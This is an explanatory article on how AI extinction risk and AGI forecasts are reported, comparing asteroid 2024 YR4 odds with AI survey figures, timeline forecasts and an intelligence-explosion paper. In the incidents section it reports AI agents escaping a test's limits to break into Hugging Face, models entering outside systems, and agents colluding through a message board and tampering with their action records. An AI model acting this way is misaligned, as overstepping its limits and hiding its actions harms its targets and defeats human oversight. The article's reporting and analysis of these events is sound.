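Even a direct hit by 2024 YR4 would have been a local disaster. The asteroid is about 60 metres wide, according to James Webb Space Telescope observations. A meteor about a third as wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people. 2024 YR4 still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon when it faded from view, but ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that new Webb observations ruled that out too.

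### Searching for asteroids and moving one

Governments began looking for dangerous asteroids before they had found one. In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth objects wider than one kilometre within ten years. A statement that year on the asteroid 1997 XF11 put the chance that an undiscovered object of that size would hit the Earth at about 1 in 100,000 a year. NASA has since passed the 90% target. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can usually rule out an impact, so the search itself reduces the risk from unknown objects. In 2005 Congress set a harder goal, to find 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres.

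NASA has also tested a way to deflect asteroids. Its DART spacecraft hit the small asteroid Dimorphos at about 22,500 kilometres an hour on 26 September 2022. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit around a larger asteroid from 11 hours and 55 minutes to 11 hours and 23 minutes, a far bigger change than astronomers expected, according to Science News' *NASA's DART mission successfully shoved an asteroid* (2022). Neither asteroid threatened Earth, so NASA could test the method safely.

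### Where the AI figures come from

Tegmark's phrase "half of AI researchers" is based on the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It got 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

For the main question, respondents assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. Nearly half of respondents (48%) gave it at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave it none. They weren't pessimists on the whole, since the mean for "extremely good" was 24%.

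Extinction is only an example in that question, so someone could give "extremely bad" 10% while thinking of a permanent worldwide dictatorship. AI Impacts therefore also asked some respondents a more specific question. It asked one group how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species," and another how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause that outcome.

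| What the question asked about | Median answer | Did half give at least 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | Nearly (48%) |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI advances | 5% | No |
| The same, caused by a loss of control over AI | 10% | Yes |

The two answers about extinction are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all the ways combined. AI Impacts suggests that the inconsistency may be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that the more detailed scenario may have seemed more believable.

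Tegmark wrote that half of AI researchers give AI "at least 10% chance of causing human extinction." That is true of the loss-of-control question, if severe disempowerment counts as extinction, and nearly true of the main question, which wasn't only about extinction. It is false of the broader question about extinction. His claim has a basis, but it best fits the most alarming of the three results, and he left out the wording that would have shown readers this. A safer claim would have been that at least half of those who answered each question put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 5% or more.

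The phrase "AI researchers" also suggests a broader group than the one that answered the survey. More than four in five of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't reply, and it isn't clear whether those who did were more worried than the rest. AI Impacts gave each participant a random selection of questions, and only 149 people answered the broader extinction question and 162 the one about loss of control. With 162 answers, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, before allowing for the people who never replied.

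A larger survey in 2023 produced similar results (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). It had 2,778 respondents, nearly four times as many as the 2022 survey, from six publication venues instead of two. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Katja Grace, the lead researcher, who ran the survey again in 2024, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is, and that the brief write-up of the 2022 survey may be partly to blame. The similar result from a larger sample supports her by making it less likely that the 2022 figures were a fluke, but it can't show that the respondents are right about the future.

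Ord's 10% for AI comes from a table in his book *The Precipice* (2020) that also covers asteroids. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid or comet and 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with ours, which makes AI 100,000 times as likely to cause one. Ord warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, but even if both estimates were off by that much, AI would still be more than 10,000 times as likely to cause one.

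Scientists can count the large asteroids and work out where most of them are going. There is nothing similar to count for AI, so Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI this century is a reasoned judgement. He started from what he took to be the experts' view, that there is about an even chance this century of AI that outperforms people at almost everything. His estimate therefore implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives.

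Individual estimates are even looser. Journalists call them "p(doom)," short for the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several: 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Yann LeCun calls any such number a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These people may not be estimating the same thing, because some use "doom" to mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

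### What the comparison gets right

Tegmark's main point was that people should respond to a small chance of an enormous loss, and asteroid policy follows this principle. A 1% chance that a 60-metre asteroid would destroy a local area was enough to prompt a notice to the United Nations. The asteroid in his essay would score 6 or 7 on the Torino scale, levels at which governments may need to start contingency planning even if the impact is decades away. AI has no similar rule, although many researchers put the chance of something far worse than the destruction of a city at 5% or 10%.

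Russell's argument about lead time also holds up. NASA tested asteroid deflection on Dimorphos before anyone needed it, because there might not be time to invent the method after finding an asteroid on course for the Earth. If making superintelligence safe is a hard research problem, it makes sense to start early for the same reason.

The rules for responding to asteroids depend on numbers that astronomers can check. International guidelines suggest planning a space mission once an object wider than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years. The asteroid 2024 YR4 met these conditions, according to estimates at the time. The space agencies that met on 5 February 2025 still decided it was too early to recommend a mission, because telescopes could keep collecting data until April or May. The agencies would lose little by waiting, and the new data would probably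 settle the question. Nobody can give a similar date by which more observation will settle whether AI is going to kill everyone.

### Where it breaks down

AI risk and asteroid risk differ most in where the odds come from. JPL's methods have a track record, including a correct prediction that 2018 LA, a small asteroid that came down over Botswana, would hit the Earth. Forecasts of human extinction can't build up a similar record. Extinction would leave no one to check them, and survival wouldn't show that a 10% forecast was wrong, because forecasters who gave that figure already thought humanity would probably survive.

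New evidence can also resolve an asteroid threat quickly, but it has not brought researchers much closer to agreement about AI risk. About a week of new data cut the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth from 3.1% almost to zero. AI Impacts asked researchers its main question in both 2016 and 2022. AI improved enormously in between, and researchers learned a great deal about it, but their median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% both times, while the mean rose from 9% to 14%.

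People who forecast AI risk disagree far more than astronomers do about asteroids. The highest of the three centres' estimates for the asteroid 2024 YR4 was about a third higher than the lowest. In a forecasting tournament about existential risks, estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Even after leaving out the people who answered zero, the higher figure is nearly 400,000 times the lower.

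Tegmark's imaginary astronomers are therefore unrealistic. If half of all astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity and the other half didn't, they would compare data and quickly find the mistake. The p(doom) figures are more like the Minor Planet Center's message of 11 March 1998, when an expert body said a disaster was possible before anyone had done a calculation. JPL could do one at once, but there is no equivalent for AI, so reporters who quote these odds shouldn't expect a correction the next day.

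Disagreement isn't reassuring, though. The quarter of respondents who gave AI no chance of an extremely bad outcome can't check their answer any better than Yampolskiy can check his. Axios suggests that people inside an AI lab can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and it's reasonable to worry about a technology whose makers are that uncertain.

The timing differs too. Astronomers knew almost from the beginning that if 2024 YR4 hit the Earth, the date would be 22 December 2032. They also knew that after the spring of 2025 their next good chance to observe it would probably be in 2028, four years before the possible impact. With AI, both the event and the date are uncertain, and the main AI Impacts question was only about "the long run." That makes it much harder to say when preparation is premature and when it is too late.

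### "People are building this asteroid"

Binzel told Felton that with 2024 YR4, "Nature already has settled the question. We just don't know that answer yet." The asteroid was going to hit or miss whatever anyone thought. The outcome for AI is still undecided because it depends on what companies build, how carefully they test it and whether governments step in.

NASA's 3.1% was the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody interfered, whereas estimates of AI risk can depend on how people are expected to respond. The AI Impacts questions didn't specify what respondents should assume about regulation, so two researchers could agree about every technical problem and still give very different answers because one trusts governments more. Ord's estimates allowed for the possibility that people would start to take the risks seriously. A low AI estimate may therefore reflect confidence that others will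 act on the warnings, so it is a bad reason to ignore them.

AI companies and their investors also stand to make fortunes, whereas nobody would have earned anything from an impact by 2024 YR4. Many people will benefit from useful AI products long before anything goes wrong, if it ever does. Tegmark observed that most AI researchers get funding, directly or indirectly, from big technology companies, and quoted Upton Sinclair's line about how hard it is to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. He thought there were also more innocent explanations, such as the difficulty of fearing something nobody has experienced.

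A serious objection to the comparison is that people are building AI and can stop. Talk of an asteroid makes AI sound like something that is simply happening to the world, so readers may hope for a clever rescue when they should be asking who gave anyone permission to build it. An aircraft is a better comparison here. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety warning passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. People who heard that would want the government to ground those aircraft.

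Someone who likes the asteroid comparison can reply that human responsibility makes inaction worse. People may lack the technology to stop an asteroid, but they would have much less of an excuse for a disaster they could have avoided by not building the AI that caused it.

The objection and the reply are both sound, but both treat humanity as a single decision-maker. A company that stops work leaves its rivals to carry on, which is why Tegmark wrote that "No player can pause alone." A small country with no AI companies can't stop the work, so superintelligence might look very much like an asteroid from there. The comparison is least accurate for people in Washington, Beijing and the head offices of AI companies, who have the most control over the outcome and can use the comparison as an excuse.

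The remedies differ as well. Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful mission, and almost everyone would want it to succeed. A halt to superintelligence would have to last, and would cost some people a lot of money. The other option is to make superintelligence safe, but that is harder to test in advance. NASA could rehearse deflection on Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid, because dangerous asteroids obey the same physics. Nobody can rehearse controlling superintelligence in this way, because a method that controls today's AI might fail on a system much cleverer than its designers. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment.

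### "Nobody has seen this asteroid"

Astronomers had images of the asteroid 2024 YR4, but nobody has observed a superintelligence, and some people doubt that anyone could build one. Critics can therefore say that there is nothing to track and no orbit to calculate. If an astronomer warned of a particular asteroid that no telescope had detected, other astronomers would rightly ignore the warning.

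But governments do act on asteroids that nobody has seen. Congress asked for the 1998 search in order to find them. Astronomers found 2024 YR4 only after it had passed the Earth, so the lack of a sighting doesn't prove safety. AI is also partly visible, since companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI and anyone can try their current systems.

This reply is limited because scientists can estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered from the ones they have found, but they have no superintelligences to extrapolate from. Today's models may give an early view of the danger, or they may turn out to be quite different from it. Congress also responded to undiscovered asteroids by funding a search for them, and didn't ask NASA to launch a deflection mission without a target. By that precedent, an unobserved danger from AI clearly justifies research, testing and monitoring, but a complete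 halt needs a further argument.

The usual argument for acting before there is clear proof that a superintelligence is dangerous is that the first such proof could be the disaster itself. If so, waiting for it would be a mistake. Astronomers, by contrast, discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 almost eight years before the day it might have hit Earth, so this reason to fear AI does not depend on a resemblance to asteroids.

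### Why 3% and 10% aren't comparable

A news report might say that in February 2025 an asteroid had a 3% chance of hitting the Earth, and that AI researchers give AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Readers would naturally conclude that AI is about three times as dangerous.

The asteroid's 3% came from more than 400 measurements of its position, and three teams calculated it separately. It applied to a single day in 2032, and new measurements eliminated it within days. The 10% for AI is the median of 162 people's individual judgements. It has no date, and no measurement can confirm or eliminate it. People who answered a broader question gave a median of 5%.

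The losses are even less alike. Suppose 2024 YR4 had hit a large city and killed a million people, which is pessimistic because most of the Earth is ocean or thinly populated land. A 3% chance of a million deaths is an expected 30,000 deaths, while a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people is an expected 800 million. If both probabilities are right, the expected death toll from AI is about 27,000 times the asteroid's, so comparing only the percentages greatly understates the difference.

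That condition is very uncertain. The two dangers would be equal if the chance of extinction from AI were about 1 in 270,000. Most estimates that newspapers quote are far higher, but the lowest ones in the forecasting tournament are below that figure, which would have made the asteroid the greater danger.

Ord's estimates are fairer to compare, because they cover equally serious disasters over the same hundred years. But a journalist who printed "1 in 1,000,000" next to "1 in 10" would still have to explain that the asteroid figure is based on a count of asteroids and the AI figure on one philosopher's judgement.

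## How do forecasts and incidents become reports that AGI is imminent?

A predicted date for AGI needs as much explanation as a probability of disaster. A careful forecast includes a definition of AGI, a probability distribution over many years, and often a condition that has to hold first, but a headline usually has room for only one year.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by 2033 and an 85% chance by 2100. A journalist could write "AGI could arrive next year," "AGI expected by 2033" or "Expert says AGI may not come this century," and all three would have a basis in the forecast. The median, 2033, is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. It isn't necessarily the most likely year for AGI to arrive.

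### What the 2026 forecasts were about

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The project shortened its timelines slightly again in a later update.

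The milestone is defined by a hypothetical choice between a company's AI and its engineers. A company could value its AI more and still keep both, and an AI that writes excellent software might be unable to run a hospital. AI Productivity nevertheless calls the milestone "AI replaces coders." In *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, Smith turns a forecast about programming into one about AGI. The site labels Smith's article as AI-generated.

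*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute on a panel of experts called LEAP, gives a much later date. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Their median estimate for the year this would happen, if it did, was 2050. The institute set a high bar for AGI, which had to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

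A panellist who gave both median answers thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it does come, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, which makes the overall chance of AGI by 2050 only 40%. Reporting the survey's 2050 figure as "Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition and would overstate this panellist's confidence.

In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed different dates for "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system."

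| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | An AGI company would give up its human software engineers before its AI | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | The same | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
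| Superforecasters, who have strong track records | The same | 2047 |

Kokotajlo's mid-2028 and the LEAP experts' 2050 are forecasts of different events, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the forecasters disagree. One person could accept both dates. An AI company could prefer AI to its programmers in 2028, and it could still take another two decades for AI to beat the best lawyers, accountants and teachers at their own jobs and for a panel to agree that it has. The forecasters probably do disagree, though, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI that can code to speed up the rest of AI research, which would make a 22-year wait surprising.

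*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses how the Forecasting Research Institute misreported its own survey results. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say that a given scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030. The average answer for one scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as the scenario's probability. But an expert who is sure that the scenario won't happen could still expect 23% of the panel to say that it had. The institute has since changed the wording.

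80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts and found that every group had in recent years shortened its estimates of how long AGI will take to arrive. It found none of the forecasts especially reliable, and concluded that they neither establish that AGI will arrive soon nor rule it out. These findings support a headline saying that experts now expect AGI sooner, but not one saying that it will arrive by 2030.

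### A scenario with a date and a book without one

Kokotajlo and Lifland were already well known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future that they released with three co-authors in April 2025. In the story, AI overtakes the best human programmers in 2027 and then speeds up AI research. In one of its two endings, a superintelligence wipes out humanity.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He accepts that vague stories are more likely to come true, but thinks detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to work with. The probability that a story is entirely right falls quickly as details are added. If it has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. The scenario's timeline was close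 to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, but his median had moved to 2028 by publication. The title was still *AI 2027*, so a reader who saw only the title would have taken one dated story for the team's best guess.

Kevin Roose covered the scenario for the New York Times in *This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead* (2025). The headline presents the scenario as a forecast, but Roose also quoted Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and thought it didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. Farhadi's criticism is reasonable when applied to the dates, but it matters less when people use the scenario to think through how AI companies and governments might behave.

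Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a bolder claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but they didn't give a year. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Someone could accept this and still expect to live a long life because they doubt that anyone will manage to build it.

Newspaper and magazine reviews tended to focus on the claim that AI would kill everyone, without the condition that someone first builds superintelligence. The Guardian presented its favourable review as an explanation of "how AI could kill us all." In New Scientist, Jacob Aron's review, *No, AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what this new book says* (2025), called the argument superficially appealing but fatally flawed. Adam Becker titled his hostile review in The Atlantic *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying* (2025), accusing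 the doomsayers of serving the industry they condemn. The Guardian and New Scientist headlines contradict each other, but readers can't tell from either whether the reviewer thinks superintelligence is possible, or how soon it might arrive.

### The intelligence-explosion paper

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), a paper that gave journalists several dramatic numbers. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The lead author, Alan Chan, works at the research organisation GovAI. His co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous researchers in the field, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark.

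They argue that AI could speed up its own development. AI already does much of the work of building AI. At Anthropic, it wrote over 80% of approved code by May 2026, and the share of research and development that it completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Once AI matches expert researchers, one company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of them, provided each costs about as much to run as today's systems. These AI researchers could build better AI, which would do the next round of research faster.

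Chan and colleagues name four things that could hold this back:

- New ideas get harder to find, so the same progress takes more and more work.
- Experiments need computing power, and training needs data.
- Some tasks may be hard to automate.
- Some steps take a long time whoever does them, such as training runs of three months or more.

They describe the evidence that AI can overcome these obstacles as preliminary and mixed. The limited data on computing power suggest that software alone couldn't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

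The number that attracted the most attention was "five weeks," the time in which AI might make a year's worth of progress at today's pace. The calculation starts from the day when AI does all the work of AI research. It depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which measures the growth of the automated workforce against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a steady rate if it is exactly 1, and fades if it is below 1.

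Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the averages behind those estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 3.4 months, and nine take about 17 months in all. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as now, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take no more than about five weeks.

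The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90% range for *r* extends well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, so the data are compatible with slowing progress. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, which may have made software research look more productive than it was. Other biases could make it look less productive, since most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

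The paper's date for the automation of long research projects is based instead on measurements by the research group METR. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete about half the time, judged by how long they take a human expert. That length used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Chan and colleagues write that "some tentative extrapolations" of the recent trend suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that last months.

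The forecast depends a lot on which trend continues. If an AI can do a task of one working day today and that length doubles every three months, it will manage a task of 256 working days in two years. If the length doubles every seven months, it will manage only about 11. An AI that succeeds half the time also falls short of what most readers would understand by "automated."

### How four outlets reported it

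Only some news reports on *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* kept the paper's hedges. Reporters without time to read the whole paper could have used GovAI's summary, which keeps the phrase "preliminary evidence" and uses "could" where the paper does.

Axios covered the paper in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026), and the technology site The Next Web covered it in *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). The Brazilian business magazine Exame ran *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (Exame, 2026), which means "Pace of AI's evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years." The Korean site iNews24 used the phrase "threat to humanity" in its headline, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026).

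| | Does automation lead to an explosion? | When will AI do months-long research projects? | What about extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | It could | By mid-2028, on "some tentative extrapolations" | A possible result of losing control, "at the extreme" |
| Olson, Axios | It "will," though this is "far from certain" further down | No date | Left out |
| Stan, The Next Web | It could | By mid-2028, still "tentative" | Kept, with "at the extreme" |
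| Exame | It could | By mid-2028, on projections in the study | Kept, with "at the extreme" |
| 정, iNews24 | It could | Mostly within two years, in the researchers' view | In the opening paragraph, as the worst case |

Stan stayed closest to the original, softening it slightly by writing that AI "could" rather than "will" automate those projects by mid-2028. Olson made the boldest change when he wrote that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion. A reader who stopped after the third paragraph would have come away thinking the explosion was certain, but Olson later listed all four obstacles under the label "Reality check." He also didn't mention the date or extinction, so someone who read his whole article would have been less alarmed than someone who read the paper.

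Exame's report is long and mostly careful, noting the limits on data and computing power and that the explosion hasn't started. However, it also says that progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half if nothing gets in the way, without explaining that this period begins only once AI does all the research. A Brazilian reader could easily count from September 2026 and expect the speedup around March 2028. The headline is misleading in a similar way. The paper's "few years" is an estimate of when AI will do most AI research, and the paper doesn't predict when, or whether, anyone will lose control.

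The changes in 정's report have more to do with where claims appear. In the paper, extinction appears in a single clause, next to the marginalisation of humanity, after a long discussion of oversight. The Korean report mentions extinction in its second sentence and leaves out marginalisation, the four obstacles, the weaknesses of current AI and the word "tentative." Hardly any sentence is false on its own, but the report reads like a warning of extinction with a two-year date nearby. Neither Exame nor iNews24 mentioned that Anthropic had used its own models to rate how much of the research AI was doing, a caution the company gave when it published the 26% figure.

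Other reports went further. Paraguay's ABC Color reported the hypothetical explosion as something that had already happened, stating in *22 gurús de la IA piden normas* (2026) that advances which used to take years now arrive in months. It also said that humans no longer write the code for developing AI, whereas according to the paper AI writes "most of" it. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn put both the five-week figure and the claim that humanity's window is closing in the headline of 董's *AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文*, which credits the paper to Hinton. The article does explain that the calculation assumes full automation and continuing returns to research.

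Famous names make a paper newsworthy, but they can also suggest more agreement than there is. Many reports called Hinton and Bengio the "godfathers of AI." The Romanian outlet HotNews.ro reported in *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă* that the third researcher with that nickname, Yann LeCun, had not taken part. A single sentence like this keeps "the godfathers warn" from sounding unanimous.

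### Incidents, a resignation and an essay

By the time the paper came out, journalists had spent most of the summer reporting on real AI incidents. In July, OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped the limits of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

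Investigators could check these events against records. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with records of their actions. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of them took part in the break-in. Stan summarises the incident as about 1,200 agents reaching the internet without authorisation, which can lead readers to overestimate how many were involved in the break-in.

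The incidents are good evidence that AI companies can lose control of their current systems, but weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks. An AI can be very good at hacking, and attack the wrong target, even if it can't do most of what a person can.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) cites a TechCrunch article of 9 September whose headline announced Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and his warning against self-improving AI. According to *Máquinas poderosas*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, he wrote that the people building AI genuinely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His resignation was an event, but his statement is a claim about what other people believe might happen. A journalist can confirm the resignation with a phone call and the belief with a survey of AI company staff, but neither would confirm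 the danger. Within days the Brazilian newspaper Correio do Povo ran *IA pode aniquilar a humanidade?* ("Can AI annihilate humanity?"), a title whose question mark lets an editor print the prediction without vouching for it.

Three days after the resignation, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. He also wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry." Unlike Coxon's warning, this claim is about the present, and independent evaluators with enough access could test it.

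The word "pace" gave translators trouble. In Veja, Amodei says people need to slow the rate at which they improve AI's abilities. *Há algo que precisamos fazer agora mesmo em relação à inteligência artificial* (Klein, 2026), a New York Times column translated by the Brazilian site InfoMoney, argues that pacing the frontier isn't enough. But the Portuguese subheading uses "acompanhe a fronteira," which reads more like "keep up with the frontier." Readers of that line could think Amodei's supporters wanted to go faster.

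By late September reporters were combining the incidents with the forecasts. Olson followed the paper's claims with Axios's own report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. He noted that most aren't known to have caused any real-world harm. A photo caption in Exame calls the Hugging Face break-in one of the threads running through the paper, although it appears there mainly as an example of weak oversight. ABC Color mentioned a growing number of cases in which AI had acted on computer systems without a human decision, but did not mention that people had decided to run the tests.

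Reports can reasonably connect incidents to forecasts. If companies struggle to contain today's agents, that is a reason to worry about stronger ones, as Chan and colleagues themselves argue. But an incident can make a forecast of imminent AGI feel confirmed without testing it, since the break-in could have happened even if AGI were fifty years away.

Hinton joined in on 3 October. According to 董, he posted that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon. Hinton was describing a change of opinion among experts, but 董 introduces his post by saying that a theoretical discussion is turning into an imminent real-world challenge.

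### Who thought the alarm was overdone?

Many of the best-known objectors disputed the remedy. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace lets it train its models safely, according to Veja. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that spreading threatening narratives would only disrupt global governance. Donald Trump opposed limits because he feared China would overtake the United States, according to ABC Color. Each of these positions could be right or wrong regardless of how likely an intelligence explosion is.

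Jensen Huang of Nvidia questioned the sincerity of the people giving the warnings. Exame quotes him as saying that nobody is building more computing capacity than those who are asking to be slowed down. He has a point, and reporters should ask what a company that issues a warning is doing about it. But a company may fear a race and still take part because its rivals won't stop. Huang also has a financial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips these companies are competing to buy.

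News coverage gave less prominence to doubts about the forecast itself. In its explainer *¿Qué es la automejora recursiva?*, the Argentine newspaper El Día wrote that there is no consensus on whether runaway self-improvement will happen or what it would do. Toby Ord, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten, writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that it is "entirely possible" for self-improvement to bring important growth in AI's abilities that falls short of an explosion.

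## How much AI news is about extinction, and who supplies the warnings?

Individual news reports show how journalists handle warnings about AI, but not how often they print them. Researchers have to go through thousands of articles to measure that, and the results depend heavily on what they count.

### Coverage before ChatGPT

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched every article the New York Times published between January 1986 and mid-2016, more than three million in total, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs about AI. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated it from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes or fears from a list it contained.

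Fast and Horvitz found that optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one in one newspaper's coverage. Over thirty years, they counted only 231 mentions of people losing control of AI. That count may be too high, because they included a fear if just one of the three workers labelling the text marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Losing control also isn't the same as extinction, and they had a separate category for machines replacing or killing people. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period. They found a similar rise in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, so the trend wasn't limited to one newspaper.

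Coverage of AI in general rose sharply in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz weren't sure why, but noted that the rise followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. Horvitz had co-chaired the study behind that meeting, so he had helped generate some of the coverage he later measured.

British coverage a few years later was mostly about products. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises a 2018 study of eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many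 as relied on governments. Elon Musk alone appeared in 12% of the articles. Brennen and Nielsen, who wrote the study, were worried about hype rather than doom. They complained in *An Industry-Led Debate* that journalists often amplified companies' self-interested claims about what AI could do.

### How common is extinction in AI news?

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared AI coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after it. They used 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. Coverage rose tenfold, although they found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones. They used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it describes, such as someone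 giving a warning. After the launch, journalists linked AI more closely with danger, and experts and political leaders became more prominent in the coverage.

Danger is a much wider category than extinction, though. The paper's example of a warning is a sentence about artists who object to AI-generated images. Its collection also ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the one-sentence statement on extinction came out, so it misses almost all the coverage of that statement.

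*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the most useful source on how much AI news covers existential risk. It examines 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 168 outlets in 27 countries. The study used GPT-4o to list the harms each article described and sort them into categories. Of these articles, 16,312 (38%) described at least one harm.

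| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Harm to society, including economic harm (25.3%) and deception or manipulation (18.5%) | 50.6% |
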